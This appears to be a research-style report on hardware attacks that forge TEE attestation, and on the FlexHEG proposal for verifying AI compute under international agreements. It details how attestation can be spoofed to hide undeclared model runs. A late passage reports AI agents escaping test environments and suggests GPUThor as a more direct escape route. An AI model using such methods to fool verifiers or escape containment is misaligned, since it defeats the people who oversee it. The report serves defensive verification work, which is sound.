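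However, an attacker could tamper with the counters too, so the processor has to protect them. Processors handle memory in 64-byte blocks, and a terabyte contains about 17 billion of them. With a seven-byte counter for each block, the counters would take up 120 gigabytes, far more than fits on a processor. The processor would have to keep them in ordinary memory and protect them with a tree of hashes, like the ones in transparency logs, and checking the tree would slow down memory access. Chuang and colleagues say that Intel adopted the weaker encryption to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

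### The two attacks on older memory

DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory. All four attacks require someone to open the server and fit the interposer, and the attacker must also control the server's operating system or hypervisor.

| Attack | Published | Products affected | Equipment | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Under €50 | Redirects reads and writes |
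| WireTap | October 2025 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | About $1,000 | Records traffic |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records traffic |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 | Discards writes |

(The DDRop figure covers parts only, not the researchers' time.)

Battering RAM makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, which is called aliasing. Processors check for aliases at startup, but the interposer behaves normally until the attacker switches it on after the check. The attacker can then use one address to copy or replace protected data at the other.

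Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, describes two results. On Intel's SGX, the researchers captured ciphertext from a victim's protected program and replayed it into their own protected program, where the processor decrypted it. On AMD's SEV-SNP, they saved the encrypted measurement of a legitimate virtual machine and put it back while a backdoored virtual machine was starting. AMD's security processor then attested that the backdoored machine was genuine.

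WireTap only observes traffic on the memory bus. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built a dictionary of ciphertexts and used it to recover SGX attestation keys. They told The Hacker News (2025) that an attacker with those keys can pose as genuine SGX hardware while running the code unprotected. They regard WireTap and Battering RAM as complementary, since WireTap mainly breaks confidentiality and Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity.

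On 22 October 2025, Keysight wrote that neither attack applied directly to DDR5 memory or to Intel's newer TDX. That reassurance lasted six days.

### TEE.fail and the borrowed GPU

TEE.fail came from the same two universities as WireTap and used outdated, second-hand laboratory equipment. The interposer could monitor only one memory channel, while Intel requires at least 16 for TDX. The team therefore changed the operating system to route the data they wanted through that channel. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes about three minutes.

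The main target was the key that certifies an Intel processor's attestation keys. An Intel program inside a TEE holds the certifying key and uses it to make signatures of this form:

s = (h + r × d) ÷ k

Here d is the private key, h is a hash of the message, and k is a secret number that the program uses once. The arithmetic wraps around at a large fixed number, like hours on a clock. The numbers r and s are the signature, which is public, so anyone who learns k can solve the equation for d.

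The random number k is 256 bits long, too long to guess, but the program processes it a few bits at a time and fetches an entry from a small table in memory for each piece. If the pieces are four bits long, the table has 16 entries. An attacker who can recognise their ciphertexts learns four bits of k from each fetch, and all of k from 64 fetches. Chuang and colleagues recovered a key from a single signature this way.

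They then certified their own attestation keys and could sign any SGX or TDX report. The processor they attacked had all of Intel's updates and the status "UpToDate", so a Verifier who rejected old firmware would still have accepted the reports.

The stolen key also undermined NVIDIA's attestation, although the team did not extract any key from a GPU. Only software in the virtual machine ties a GPU's report to the machine using that GPU, and that software is verified through the CPU's report. Chuang and colleagues forged the CPU's report and presented it with a genuine GPU report from a different computer. Two applications built with Phala Network's dstack toolkit, one of them a chat interface for a language model, accepted both reports while running without any TEE protection.

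A Prover could use the same method to run an undeclared model on ordinary GPUs while a compliant GPU elsewhere supplied the reports. Apple's rule requiring two independent roots of trust would not by itself prevent this, because NVIDIA's root remained sound during the attack but its report described the wrong machine.

On AMD, the team tested Zen 5 processors, which have a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor. The feature stops attacks by malicious software but not by someone reading the memory bus. The researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. This was a serious loss of confidentiality, but the keys belonged to the customer's software and were not the ones AMD's chips use to sign attestations.

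### DDRop and the forged measurement

DDR5's redesigned command system blocks Battering RAM's aliasing. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack to interfere with DDR5 traffic instead of just recording it. Its interposer makes the memory discard selected writes, and the processor gets no warning. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026) explains that an attacker can fit the interposer in minutes and carry out the rest of the attack in software. TEE.fail was easier to notice because it had to slow down the memory bus, while DDRop runs at full speed.

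The most serious results involve Intel TDX. Every virtual machine has page tables, which translate the addresses it uses into physical locations in memory. A hypervisor that could edit them could give one virtual machine access to another's data, so trusted Intel firmware keeps them encrypted. When the firmware adds a new page to a table, it first fills the page with blank entries. If DDRop discards those writes, the page keeps whatever data the attacker left there, and the attacker's virtual machine can then reach any location in memory.

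This access allowed De Meulemeester and colleagues to make a virtual machine running their own software appear trusted. When a virtual machine starts, the firmware stores its measurement in a control record, encrypted with that virtual machine's key. The researchers started their virtual machine, then used the altered page tables to replace the measurement in its record with that of a legitimate program. When the virtual machine requested an attestation, the firmware put the false measurement into a valid report.

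DDRop therefore doesn't need a stolen key. The processor is genuine and the signature is real, so nothing in the report looks suspicious. In the earlier example of a regulator with a secret list of genetic sequences, every comparison would succeed, and the regulator would release its list to a program that could copy it.

Two other attacks work only in TDX's default mode, logical integrity. The researchers could read another virtual machine's memory. They could also switch a victim into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor copy the victim's memory in readable form. The debug setting is encrypted with the victim's key, so they could only overwrite it with random data, and each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of success. They then restored the original data, and the victim's attestation showed no change.

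TDX also has an optional mode called cryptographic integrity, which prevents tampering with data encrypted under a different key. It would protect the victim in both of these cases, so it is useful to a cloud customer with a malicious host. It does not stop the forged measurement, the forgery a dishonest Prover would most want, because the attacker's virtual machine and its control record share a key.

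DDRop can also interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD processors, though SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect there as more limited.

### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD do not dispute the findings. In its reply to the two DDR4 attacks, Intel wrote that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access, and no protection against alteration or replay. It noted that it had described these limits in 2021. It also declined to list the attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. *TEE.fail* (2025) did not change Intel's position.

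AMD took the same view of Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and of TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It plans no mitigations for either, because physical attacks are outside its published threat model for SEV-SNP. SC Media reports that both companies also placed DDRop outside their threat models.

AMD has issued updates against at least one other physical attack, even though it considered the attack out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists these updates, which it released in December 2025 as an extra precaution. The memory encryption engine, however, is part of the silicon, and Chuang and colleagues report Intel's view that no update can change how it works.

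For many cloud customers, the companies' position is reasonable. Google reviewed the security of TDX and describes TDX's threat model as concerned mainly with malicious or compromised software on the host, including the hypervisor and other virtual machines. A customer worried about hackers or other tenants gets protection from them, and can rely on the cloud company to keep outsiders from installing interposers in its data centers.

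But a TEE should also keep data safe from the cloud company itself, as Schneier on Security explains. If the threat model excludes physical attacks, the customer still has to trust whoever runs the chip. KU Leuven (2025), where part of the Battering RAM team works, says that maintenance staff or government surveillance might get access, and that the attack leaves no trace. A foreign ministry that keeps its files in another country's cloud should probably not rely on these products alone.

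When the Prover owns the building, the exclusion leaves out the attacker the Verifier is worried about. The Prover doesn't have to sneak in for a few minutes, and it wouldn't matter if the memory ran slowly, since nobody else would be there to notice.

Some blockchain networks are in a similar position because they accept a valid attestation from any machine, wherever it is. Chuang and colleagues examined one of these, BuilderNet, which uses TDX to keep Ethereum transactions private while it assembles them into blocks. They showed that a malicious operator could trade ahead of users undetected. An AI treaty that accepted attestations from unguarded CPUs would have the same weakness. An attestation from an unguarded CPU of the kind on sale in 2026 shows little more than that the Prover has had access to a genuine chip.

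### How one key endangers other machines

Each Intel processor has its own key, so stealing one does not reveal the rest. But a typical check only confirms that a report's certificates lead back to Intel, so a report signed with any processor's key passes. A Prover with 10,000 servers could extract one key and use it to sign reports for all of them, or for machines that have no TEE.

A Verifier can limit the damage by listing every processor and demanding a separate report from each. The Prover would then have to attack every machine it wanted to misrepresent. Cost wouldn't be much of an obstacle, since the parts for 10,000 DDRop boards would cost about $1.6 million. But opening 10,000 servers would take many people, and any of them might reveal the attack.

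Machines that share a secret are harder to protect. Secret Network, a blockchain whose digital currency was worth $57 million in total, keeps its contracts private with one master key, which every participating computer holds inside SGX. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one computer's protected program and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's private contracts. The attack didn't require Intel's attestation keys.

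AI systems can have the same weakness. A key service might give every machine with a valid report the decryption key for a model's weights or an auditor's secret questions. An attacker would then need only one forged report to get that key. Revoking the attestation key afterwards would stop further forgeries but would not make the exposed weights or questions secret again.

### What the defences would cost

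Intel recommends its cryptographic integrity mode against attacks that use aliasing, and offers it on fifth-generation Xeon processors and some Xeon 6 models. According to Unterguggenberger, a researcher at Graz University of Technology, the processor calculates a 28-bit code from the data and a secret key, stores it with the data, and checks it whenever it reads them back. A random change has about a 1 in 268 million chance of passing. The code takes up memory bits that could otherwise help to correct errors, which seems a minor drawback. But the encryption is still deterministic, so somebody monitoring the bus can recognise repeated values. The mode doesn't provide freshness either, because old data come with an old code that is still valid.

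Encryption with counters would address the underlying weakness, but it requires new processors and would slow down memory. *TEE Anchor* calls waiting for such a fix unrealistic as of 2026, and notes that Intel dropped the version for personal computers partly because of its performance. But a Verifier might not need it for a whole server. A program that only hashes data and signs records could run on a small, slow chip with a few hundred megabytes of protected memory, even if the AI model could not.

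Another option is to put the memory inside the same sealed package as the processor, as NVIDIA does with its data-centre GPUs. An attacker then has no socket for an interposer, but buyers can't add memory later and the package has limited room. A B200 has less than a fifth of the terabyte of memory that Intel wanted its server TEEs to protect. These limits are a good reason to prefer the strongest design in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper, in which the CPU never handles the weights in readable form.

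Moving only the attestation keys to safer memory would stop fewer attacks. It would have stopped the key theft in TEE.fail, but not the theft of Secret Network's key, which belonged to an application. It also wouldn't have stopped DDRop, which changed the measurement before the processor reported it.

The remaining approach is to keep attackers away from the machines. Intel advises anyone who relies on an attestation to check how well the machine is physically protected, and says owners can identify their machines during attestation. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse their own machines, so that a customer can reject a valid report from an unknown machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) aims to assure customers that a confidential virtual machine is running in a data centre. According to Chuang and colleagues, several blockchain projects are adding such checks, along with lists of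 approved processors.

These measures suit cloud customers, who can choose a company they trust to guard its buildings. A Verifier that suspects the Prover can't rely on the Prover's endorsement of its own machines, so it would need guards or sensors overseen by both sides instead. Because DDRop takes only minutes to install, they would have to watch every repair, and large clusters need repairs often. Sealed enclosures that erase their keys when somebody opens them could reduce the need for guards.

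Guards also cannot undo an attack that happened before they arrived. A Prover could extract the keys from its processors, remove the interposer, and then invite the inspectors in. The inspectors would find ordinary servers, and the Prover could keep signing false reports with the copied keys. A Verifier would therefore do better to use new processors and track them from the factory to the guarded building, or to require new keys once the guards were in place.

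## Fabricked: forging attestation through firmware

Guards can stop somebody from fitting an interposer to a server, but they would probably not notice an administrator installing altered firmware on it. In April 2026, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde of ETH Zurich published *FABRICKED*, which describes an attack on AMD SEV-SNP that needs only altered motherboard firmware and control of the hypervisor. They used it to gain access to a protected virtual machine's memory and to obtain signed attestations for software that the virtual machine was not running.

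AMD had excluded the memory-bus attacks from its threat model, but the model does cover Fabricked, because AMD tells customers they need not trust the hypervisor or the motherboard's firmware. AMD therefore fixed the flaw, but a Verifier also needs to know how soon it would have heard about the problem and what to do about attestations it had already accepted.

### How the processor records page owners

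Encryption hides a virtual machine's memory from the hypervisor but doesn't stop the hypervisor from overwriting it. SEV-SNP therefore has a reverse map table of which virtual machine, if any, owns each page (4-kilobyte block) of memory. As in Arm's design, the hardware checks this table at every access.

A server with a terabyte of memory has about 268 million pages, so the table has to sit in ordinary memory, where the hypervisor might try to change it. The table's own entries prevent this by marking the pages that hold it as off limits, which works only if the entries are correct from the start.

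The Platform Security Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, writes those first entries. It is the root of trust on AMD's servers. It starts before the main processor cores and runs only firmware that AMD has signed. It also measures each virtual machine at launch and signs the attestation reports.

### A setup that fails and reports success

AMD's server processors consist of several smaller chips joined by an internal network called Infinity Fabric. Routing rules determine whether a request for a given address goes to memory or to a device, such as a USB controller. The security processor sets the rules for memory. The motherboard's startup firmware sets the rules for devices, because the motherboard's maker knows which devices are attached. The firmware should then have the rules locked.

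Schlüter and colleagues altered the startup firmware so that it never requested the lock, and the security processor didn't check for it. They also found that when the security processor writes to memory, the network checks the device rules first, though AMD's documentation had led them to expect otherwise. A false device rule can therefore divert those writes.

The attack happens while the server sets up SEV-SNP. The hypervisor adds a rule that sends the table's addresses to a place where no device is listening. When the security processor writes the table's first entries, the network discards them without returning an error. The security processor reports success, although the table still contains whatever the hypervisor left there. The hypervisor then removes the false rule and can edit the table at any time. DDRop discards writes in much the same way, but it needs a circuit board.

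To forge an attestation, the researchers started a legitimate virtual machine and saved its encrypted measurement. They then started a different virtual machine and, just before it asked for a report, copied the saved measurement into its control record. The security processor uses the same key for these records until the server restarts, so the copy decrypted correctly, and the forgery worked every time.

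They could also switch a virtual machine into debug mode after it had passed attestation, which let the hypervisor read and change all of the machine's memory. Each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of success, as with DDRop, but failed attempts did no harm and the victim couldn't detect them. Over 1,006 trials, the attack took 1.59 milliseconds on average.

Schlüter and colleagues tested one processor, a Zen 5 model from AMD's EPYC server range. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes the flaw as affecting "some Zen 5-based products", yet its list of fixes also covers Zen 3 and Zen 4 servers. The researchers also planned to study Intel's processors, but gave up because Intel does not document how it checks the equivalent settings. An earlier Google review found no weakness of this kind in Intel's TDX, but the reviewers complained about missing specifications and source code,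 so their finding is only weak evidence that TDX is safe.

Some motherboards accept only firmware signed by their maker. This would not stop a Prover that has its own motherboards made, as large cloud companies do.

### More flaws of the same kind

The same group soon found another attack. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde tricked the security processor into writing values of their choice to other components on the chip. They used this to disable the check that keeps outside devices from accessing protected memory, and then forged attestations on Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors in 1 to 25 milliseconds. They regard both attacks as examples of a general weakness in which an untrusted hypervisor can reconfigure the network that the security processor relies on.

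The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes another attack, in which a malicious host could run its own code inside a confidential virtual machine. Khandelwal's *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (November 2026) reports two more attacks on SEV-SNP. Both let the host read protected memory, and Mior also forges attestation reports. Like Fabricked, Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the startup firmware.

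### What a Verifier could have known

Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked to AMD on 3 August 2025 and agreed to keep it secret while AMD worked on a fix. AMD released the first server update on 26 November and published its bulletin on the flaw (CVE-2025-54510) on 14 April 2026. A Verifier that relied on public information would have learned of the flaw more than eight months after AMD did, and four and a half months after the first fix.

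No update existed until late November, so a Verifier could not have demanded one before then. Updates then became available before the flaw was publicly explained. Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge that cloud companies have to hear of a flaw before their customers do so that they can install the fix, even though those companies may be the attackers. A Prover that runs its own servers is in the same position. It would receive the new firmware and could compare it with the old version to find out what AMD had changed.

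Such gaps are common. According to The Hacker News, AMD released updates for StackWarp in July and October 2025, but the researchers did not publish until January 2026. Between StackWarp and Fabricked, AMD knew of at least one unpublished way to break SEV-SNP at all times from July 2025 to mid-April 2026. A Verifier should probably treat this as normal.

The Verifier could require the Prover to install every security update within, for example, 30 days, whether or not the vendor has explained it. Under that rule, the Prover would have had to fix Fabricked on all the main server models by mid-January, three months before the Verifier knew what the update was for. AMD's updates reach customers through server makers, however, so some might arrive too late for such a deadline. The Verifier could also ask for early warning of flaws, but AMD and rival governments might object because a government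 could use details of unpublished flaws for spying.

### Firmware versions and revocation

A Verifier can enforce updates because each attestation report includes security version numbers for the firmware. When AMD fixes a flaw, it raises the relevant number and publishes the minimum that customers should accept. These are the minimums for Fabricked.

| Server processors | Fix released | Minimum version |
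|---|---|---|
| EPYC 9005 (Zen 5) | 26 November 2025 | 5 |
| EPYC 7003 (Zen 3) | 2 December 2025 | 29, plus a separate mitigation flag |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 (Zen 4) | 15 December 2025 | 28 |

AMD's chips derive their signing key from the firmware version and a secret in the chip, so old firmware cannot sign as if it were new. Fabricked does not change the security processor's firmware. A forged report would therefore contain a false measurement but a true version number, and a Verifier that knew the minimum acceptable version could reject it.

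Rejecting old firmware versions is largely up to whoever checks the report. A report from a server without the fix still has a valid signature and a chain of certificates leading to AMD. Intel publishes signed lists that mark versions as up to date or out of date, but each customer decides what to do with an outdated machine. Vendors can revoke the certificate of a single chip whose key has leaked, but revoking every chip with old firmware would cut off honest customers who had not yet installed the update.

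Strict checks also cause false alarms. NVIDIA warned that some Hopper GPUs fail attestation with certain driver versions because the company has permanently switched off a faulty part of their memory. This repair changes the chip's measurements but doesn't make it less secure. A Verifier therefore has to keep its list of expected values current.

### Re-examining old certificates

Suppose a developer trained a model on EPYC 9005 servers from September to November 2025, and a Verifier accepted a workload certificate for every job. Nearly all the certificates would come from firmware without the fix. In April 2026, the Verifier would learn that the developer could have forged any of them, but it could not tell from the reports whether the developer had done so.

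If the Verifier had kept the full attestation reports, it could at least use the firmware versions in them to identify the doubtful certificates. A record showing only that attestation passed would be much less useful. The Verifier could then rerun a sample of the doubtful jobs on updated machines, using data the Prover had committed to at the time. Workload certificates are linked by hashes, so doubt about an early training job would extend to every later model built on its result.

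It is uncertain how far back to look, because AMD did not state in its bulletin when the flaw first appeared, and it has sold the 7003 series since 2021. Re-examination also cannot undo a leak, so an auditor who had sent confidential test questions to a vulnerable server would do best to write new ones.

### Secrets in the performance counters

A Prover can also learn secrets from a protected program without changing anything, by using a side channel, which is an indirect clue to what the program is doing, such as its timing or power use. In *CounterSEVeillance*, Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues used the processor's performance counters, which count events such as completed instructions or divisions.

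If a program processes a secret key one bit at a time, doing one multiplication for a 0 and two for a 1, anyone who can count the multiplications for each bit can work out the key. Gast and colleagues made the hypervisor interrupt a confidential virtual machine after almost every instruction and read the processor's performance counters each time. By comparing the readings with a copy of the program, they worked out which path it took at each branch that depended on the secret.

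The researchers found that the hypervisor could see 228 types of event while a confidential virtual machine was running. They recovered a 4,096-bit RSA private key from a single signature in less than eight minutes, and did so for all ten keys they tested. The systems had all of AMD's updates. In another test, they needed 31 guesses on average to find a six-digit login code.

The experiments show that the counters can reveal a program's data, because the path a program takes often depends on its data. AMD had argued that they reveal only which code is running, and that customers should protect their own software against side channels. In 2024, AMD told the researchers that it planned further protection. Switching the counters off would be simpler, but TU Graz, where part of the team works, notes that cloud companies need them to monitor their systems.

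CounterSEVeillance could let a Prover falsify results without forging an attestation. In the earlier example of a regulator's secret list of genetic sequences, a developer who extracted the scanning program's signing key could sign a false number of matches. The developer would already have a copy of the program to compare with the counters.

Programmers can prevent this by writing code that runs the same instructions whatever the secret is. Gast and colleagues think this is impractical for an entire virtual machine, which contains too much software to check. It is practical for a short program that only compares hashes and signs results, so a Verifier should keep its keys in such a program.

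### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Rowhammer is a way to change data in memory without permission to write to it. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in closely packed rows. If a program accesses one row often enough, charge leaks from the neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip.

NVIDIA's workstation GPUs can correct a single flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two. This was enough to stop earlier attacks such as *GPUBreach* (2026), which had used flipped bits to take control of the host computer. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) got past the correction by accessing the critical memory rows much more often. With error correction off, it produced about 73,000 to 378,000 flips per gigabyte on four GPU models, up to 23,500 times as many as the first attack of this kind. These included 387 double flips and two triple flips. Triple flips are especially dangerous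 because the GPU can mistake one for a single error and "correct" the data to a wrong value.

With error correction on, Lin and colleagues used an ordinary program running on an RTX A6000 to take control of the host computer. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the final step took less than two minutes. They tested only the A6000 with error correction on, because they rented the other three models from a cloud company that did not offer the setting. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) nevertheless reports that the attack worked with error correction on for all four models.

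All four GPUs are workstation models with GDDR6 memory. The same method caused no flips on four data-centre models, the A10, A30, L4 and L40. According to CyberInsider (2026), NVIDIA said that devices with HBM2e memory, the type in many A100s, showed none either. Lin and colleagues argue that triple flips would get past the A100's error correction too, but that matters only if somebody finds a way to cause them. They did not test the H100 or B200, which have extra error correction inside the memory chips, but they expect that multiple flips could defeat this as well.

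According to the research computing network OSG (2026), NVIDIA advises combining error correction with hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a GPU can reach. NVIDIA also recommends data-centre GPUs for systems that need higher assurance. The limit on host memory would make an attack harder, but one version of GPUThor worked with it switched on.

Confidential GPUs may be vulnerable to Rowhammer, because the sealed package around their memory keeps out probes but not a program already running on the GPU. In an audit, an auditor's test program and a developer's secret model may share one GPU. If Rowhammer ever works on data-centre GPUs, each side will have another reason to read the other's code before it runs.

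### Will AI tools help attackers or defenders?

AI tools that find flaws quickly could help both sides, but the evidence on TEEs is still indirect. Lin and colleagues mention AI models only as an aid to grammar and style. Schlüter and colleagues describe their work in enough detail to show where AI might have saved time. They read AMD's open-source code, reverse-engineered closed firmware, and ran automated searches for the places where it changed the routing rules. AI models can speed up all of this. Other steps needed a real server, and a Prover has plenty to experiment on. These steps included installing firmware that might stop the server from starting and investigating crashes whose only explanation was "unknown".

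AMD has the advantage that it can search its complete source code and chip designs for flaws before it sells a product. One cause of Fabricked was a missing check, and an AI tool that compared the firmware with AMD's security rules might well have found it. Open code lets outsiders join the search. Intel's secrecy kept Schlüter and colleagues from looking for a similar flaw, but it would be a weaker obstacle to a state with good AI tools and many engineers. AI therefore seems to strengthen the case for publishing the firmware that a treaty depends on.

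Attackers benefit most in the months between the release of a fix and its explanation, because AI makes it easier to compare the old and new firmware and work out what the new version repairs. A Prover could also search for flaws privately and keep them secret. Better tools would make others more likely to find and report the same flaws, which would shorten the time a secret attack stays useful.

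The attacker could even be the AI model under test. The Next Web notes that AI agents escaped from two test environments in the summer of 2026 without using any hardware flaw, and that GPUThor could give the next agent a more direct way to escape.

Over several years, AI will probably help defenders more than attackers with firmware, provided that the code is open and Verifiers insist on quick updates. But some hardware flaws can be fully fixed only by replacing parts. According to The Next Web, GPUThor's discoverers say a complete fix requires new GPU memory. Fixing the encryption weakness behind the memory-bus attacks requires new processors. Finding such flaws sooner would give attackers more time to exploit them before replacements arrived.

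## FlexHEG and the problem of trusting the chip maker

Finding flaws sooner does not help if the chip maker is working against the Verifier. The security of every TEE depends on the maker being honest, because the maker could certify a false key and use it to forge reports. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, points out that nothing in the design of attestation stops a manufacturer and a spy agency from colluding to do this. They might not be able to read the data inside a genuine TEE that was already running, but they could add a fake one to a network, perhaps without anyone noticing.

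The maker might also keep copies of genuine keys, if it generates them on its own machines and writes them into the chips. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* asks whether inspecting a chip could show that its embedded keys are trustworthy. Inspection cannot rule out copies, because copying a key leaves no mark on the chip. A chip that generates its own key avoids this problem, but the maker still has to certify that key and could also certify false ones.

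A hardware Trojan, a hidden change to a chip's circuits, could defeat every later check. For example, it might make the chip's random numbers predictable to whoever designed the change. NIST, the US standards agency, lists Trojans among the risks of a supply chain in which most chip designers rely on offshore factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) names NVIDIA, TSMC, Micron and Intel as examples of companies that could have introduced a vulnerability into an AI chip.

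Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American, so a Chinese inspector who accepted their attestations would have to believe that the US government had never asked them for a false certificate. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) mentions speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. An American inspector would have the same doubts about a Chinese chip.

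### A small processor that watches a large one

The Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG) proposal would move the root of trust out of the AI chip and into a simpler device that rivals could inspect. David Dalrymple, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), came up with the original concept. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed sealing each AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second, openly designed processor. All data and instructions would pass through this processor, and the AI chip would destroy itself if anyone tried to open the enclosure.

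ARIA then commissioned a three-part series, published in 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls the second processor a guarantee processor. In this design, self-destruction is optional, and an owner could use the device only to prove claims about its work, without letting it block anything.

The guarantee processor can be much smaller and simpler than an AI chip, and its makers can publish the design without giving away an AI company's trade secrets. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) favours placing it where data enter and leave the AI chip, so that nobody has to trust the chip's internal workings. A third party could install it there by replacing the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Amazon already uses its own network cards in NVIDIA's racks.

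The guarantee processor would check the AI chip's arithmetic by repeating a random sample of it. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be as fast as one of the 192 computing units in a Blackwell GPU, which would let it recheck about half a per cent of the work. To do that, it has to read the GPU's memory, but NVIDIA's confidential mode currently blocks outside devices from doing so, and a skilled attacker might be able to fake the data it reads.

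A separate guarantee processor is easier to audit than one built into the AI chip, but also easier to leave out. Someone who intercepted AI chips before assembly could use them without restrictions, unless the designers had made each chip work only with its guarantee processor. Building the processor into the AI chip would prevent this. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a similar approach, in which many redundant circuits inside the chip each check for a valid licence. But rivals would then have to trust the AI chip's designer again, and adding the hardware would be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to add it, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years.

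The prototypes are much less ambitious than the proposal. In 2024, a team was building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, without trying to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that relies on detailed power measurements. No public prototype of the complete device appears to exist as of late 2026, though Cankaya and colleagues cite TamperSec, a project to protect AI hardware from physical tampering. The goal in the 2025 series was large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks unachievable. Its roadmap was $10 million to $100 million of research, followed by deployment within two to four years if the device proved easy to add to existing hardware.

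### What it could check or block

A guarantee processor could confirm a chip's approximate location or show that a model had passed a test. It could encrypt a model's weights so that only approved devices could run them. If it could also block work, it could stop a training run that had used too much computing or skipped a required test.

Petrie and Aarne explain in detail how to count the computation used to train a model on many chips. If each chip just passed on a running total, some work would be counted twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. B reports a total of 3,000. If A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000.

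Each guarantee processor therefore keeps a list with a separate count for every chip that could have influenced its data, and sends the list with any results. The receiver adds any new chips and keeps the higher count for those already listed. In the example, A ends up with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the right total. A list for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data such chips exchange.

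A developer could try to get around a limit on training compute by stopping just below it, exporting the partly trained model, and bringing it back disguised as training data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor could accept outside data only if an auditor has vouched for it, or only after a delay. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 operations would take at least 30 months.

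More complicated claims require more detailed records. If each chip logged every operation at about 10 kilobytes per second, a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte per second, too much for every device to keep a full copy. Some questions cannot be answered from information on the chip. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee processor might detect that a model is looking for security holes but could not determine whether the owner intends to fix or exploit them.

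### Detecting a break-in

The enclosure has to stop the owner from bypassing the guarantee processor. In one design, a fine mesh of conducting wire runs through the walls, and sensors measure its electrical resistance, which changes if someone drills through it. A battery keeps the sensors working if someone cuts the power. Because the AI chip's memory is also inside the enclosure, an attacker would have to get through the wall before fitting an interposer like the one used in DDRop.

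Another design derives the device's secret key from the electrical properties of the mesh, so damaging the mesh destroys the key. This design needs no battery, but deriving the key can take seconds, which may be too slow to respond to some attacks.

If the goal is only to verify past work, the enclosure has to show inspectors whether someone has opened it. To prevent future violations, it must also disable the chip before an attacker can reach the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest capacitors that send a destructive surge through the chip, tiny one-way switches that permanently change its circuits, or a reactive material that burns it.

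Heat makes this harder than it is for the small security modules that banks use. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. According to a calculation in the interim report, a 700-watt chip cooled through two centimetres of copper would run 42°C hotter than the outside of the enclosure. An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to design than one around a single chip, but technicians have to open it to replace a broken chip, and an attacker who gets in reaches every chip at once.

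In April 2025, only four products on sale had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules. Nobody had publicly broken them, though researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they cannot estimate the cost per device. A talk at BSides Las Vegas (2025) warned that someone with enough time to image or modify a chip can extract its secrets.

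The cost of opening each device's enclosure matters more for some violations than for others. A state might have to open only one enclosure to steal a model's weights. It would have to open thousands to train a prohibited model, and inspectors could find some of those by random sampling.

### Who would approve a new rule

The "flexible" in FlexHEG means governments could change the rules after the chips were in use. Phones and computers accept an update if the manufacturer has signed it. A FlexHEG device would instead have a list of authorised signers and install an update only if enough of them had signed.

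Suppose five governments are on the list and an update needs four signatures. No government can impose or veto an update alone, but any two can block one. The threshold could be lower for small changes, such as adjusting a compute limit within an agreed range. An update could also change who has to approve later ones. Petrie and colleagues leave open who the signers would be, which could be just the chip's owner, a few powerful states, or a large majority of all participants.

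An owner might decline to install a stricter rule. To prevent this, devices could require a new licence every few months, and each licence could specify the oldest acceptable version of the rules. The licence could arrive by any route, so the data centre would not need an internet connection.

However, if the governments fell out and stopped signing licences, everybody's chips would stop working. The 2024 report suggested letting every device fall back permanently on a minimal set of rules, such as a limit on the size of clusters. This would protect owners from having their chips shut down, but nobody could force them to fix a security hole found in the minimal version. Countries that make their own chips could also leave gradually by producing new ones without the device.

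### Making a chip that rivals can trust

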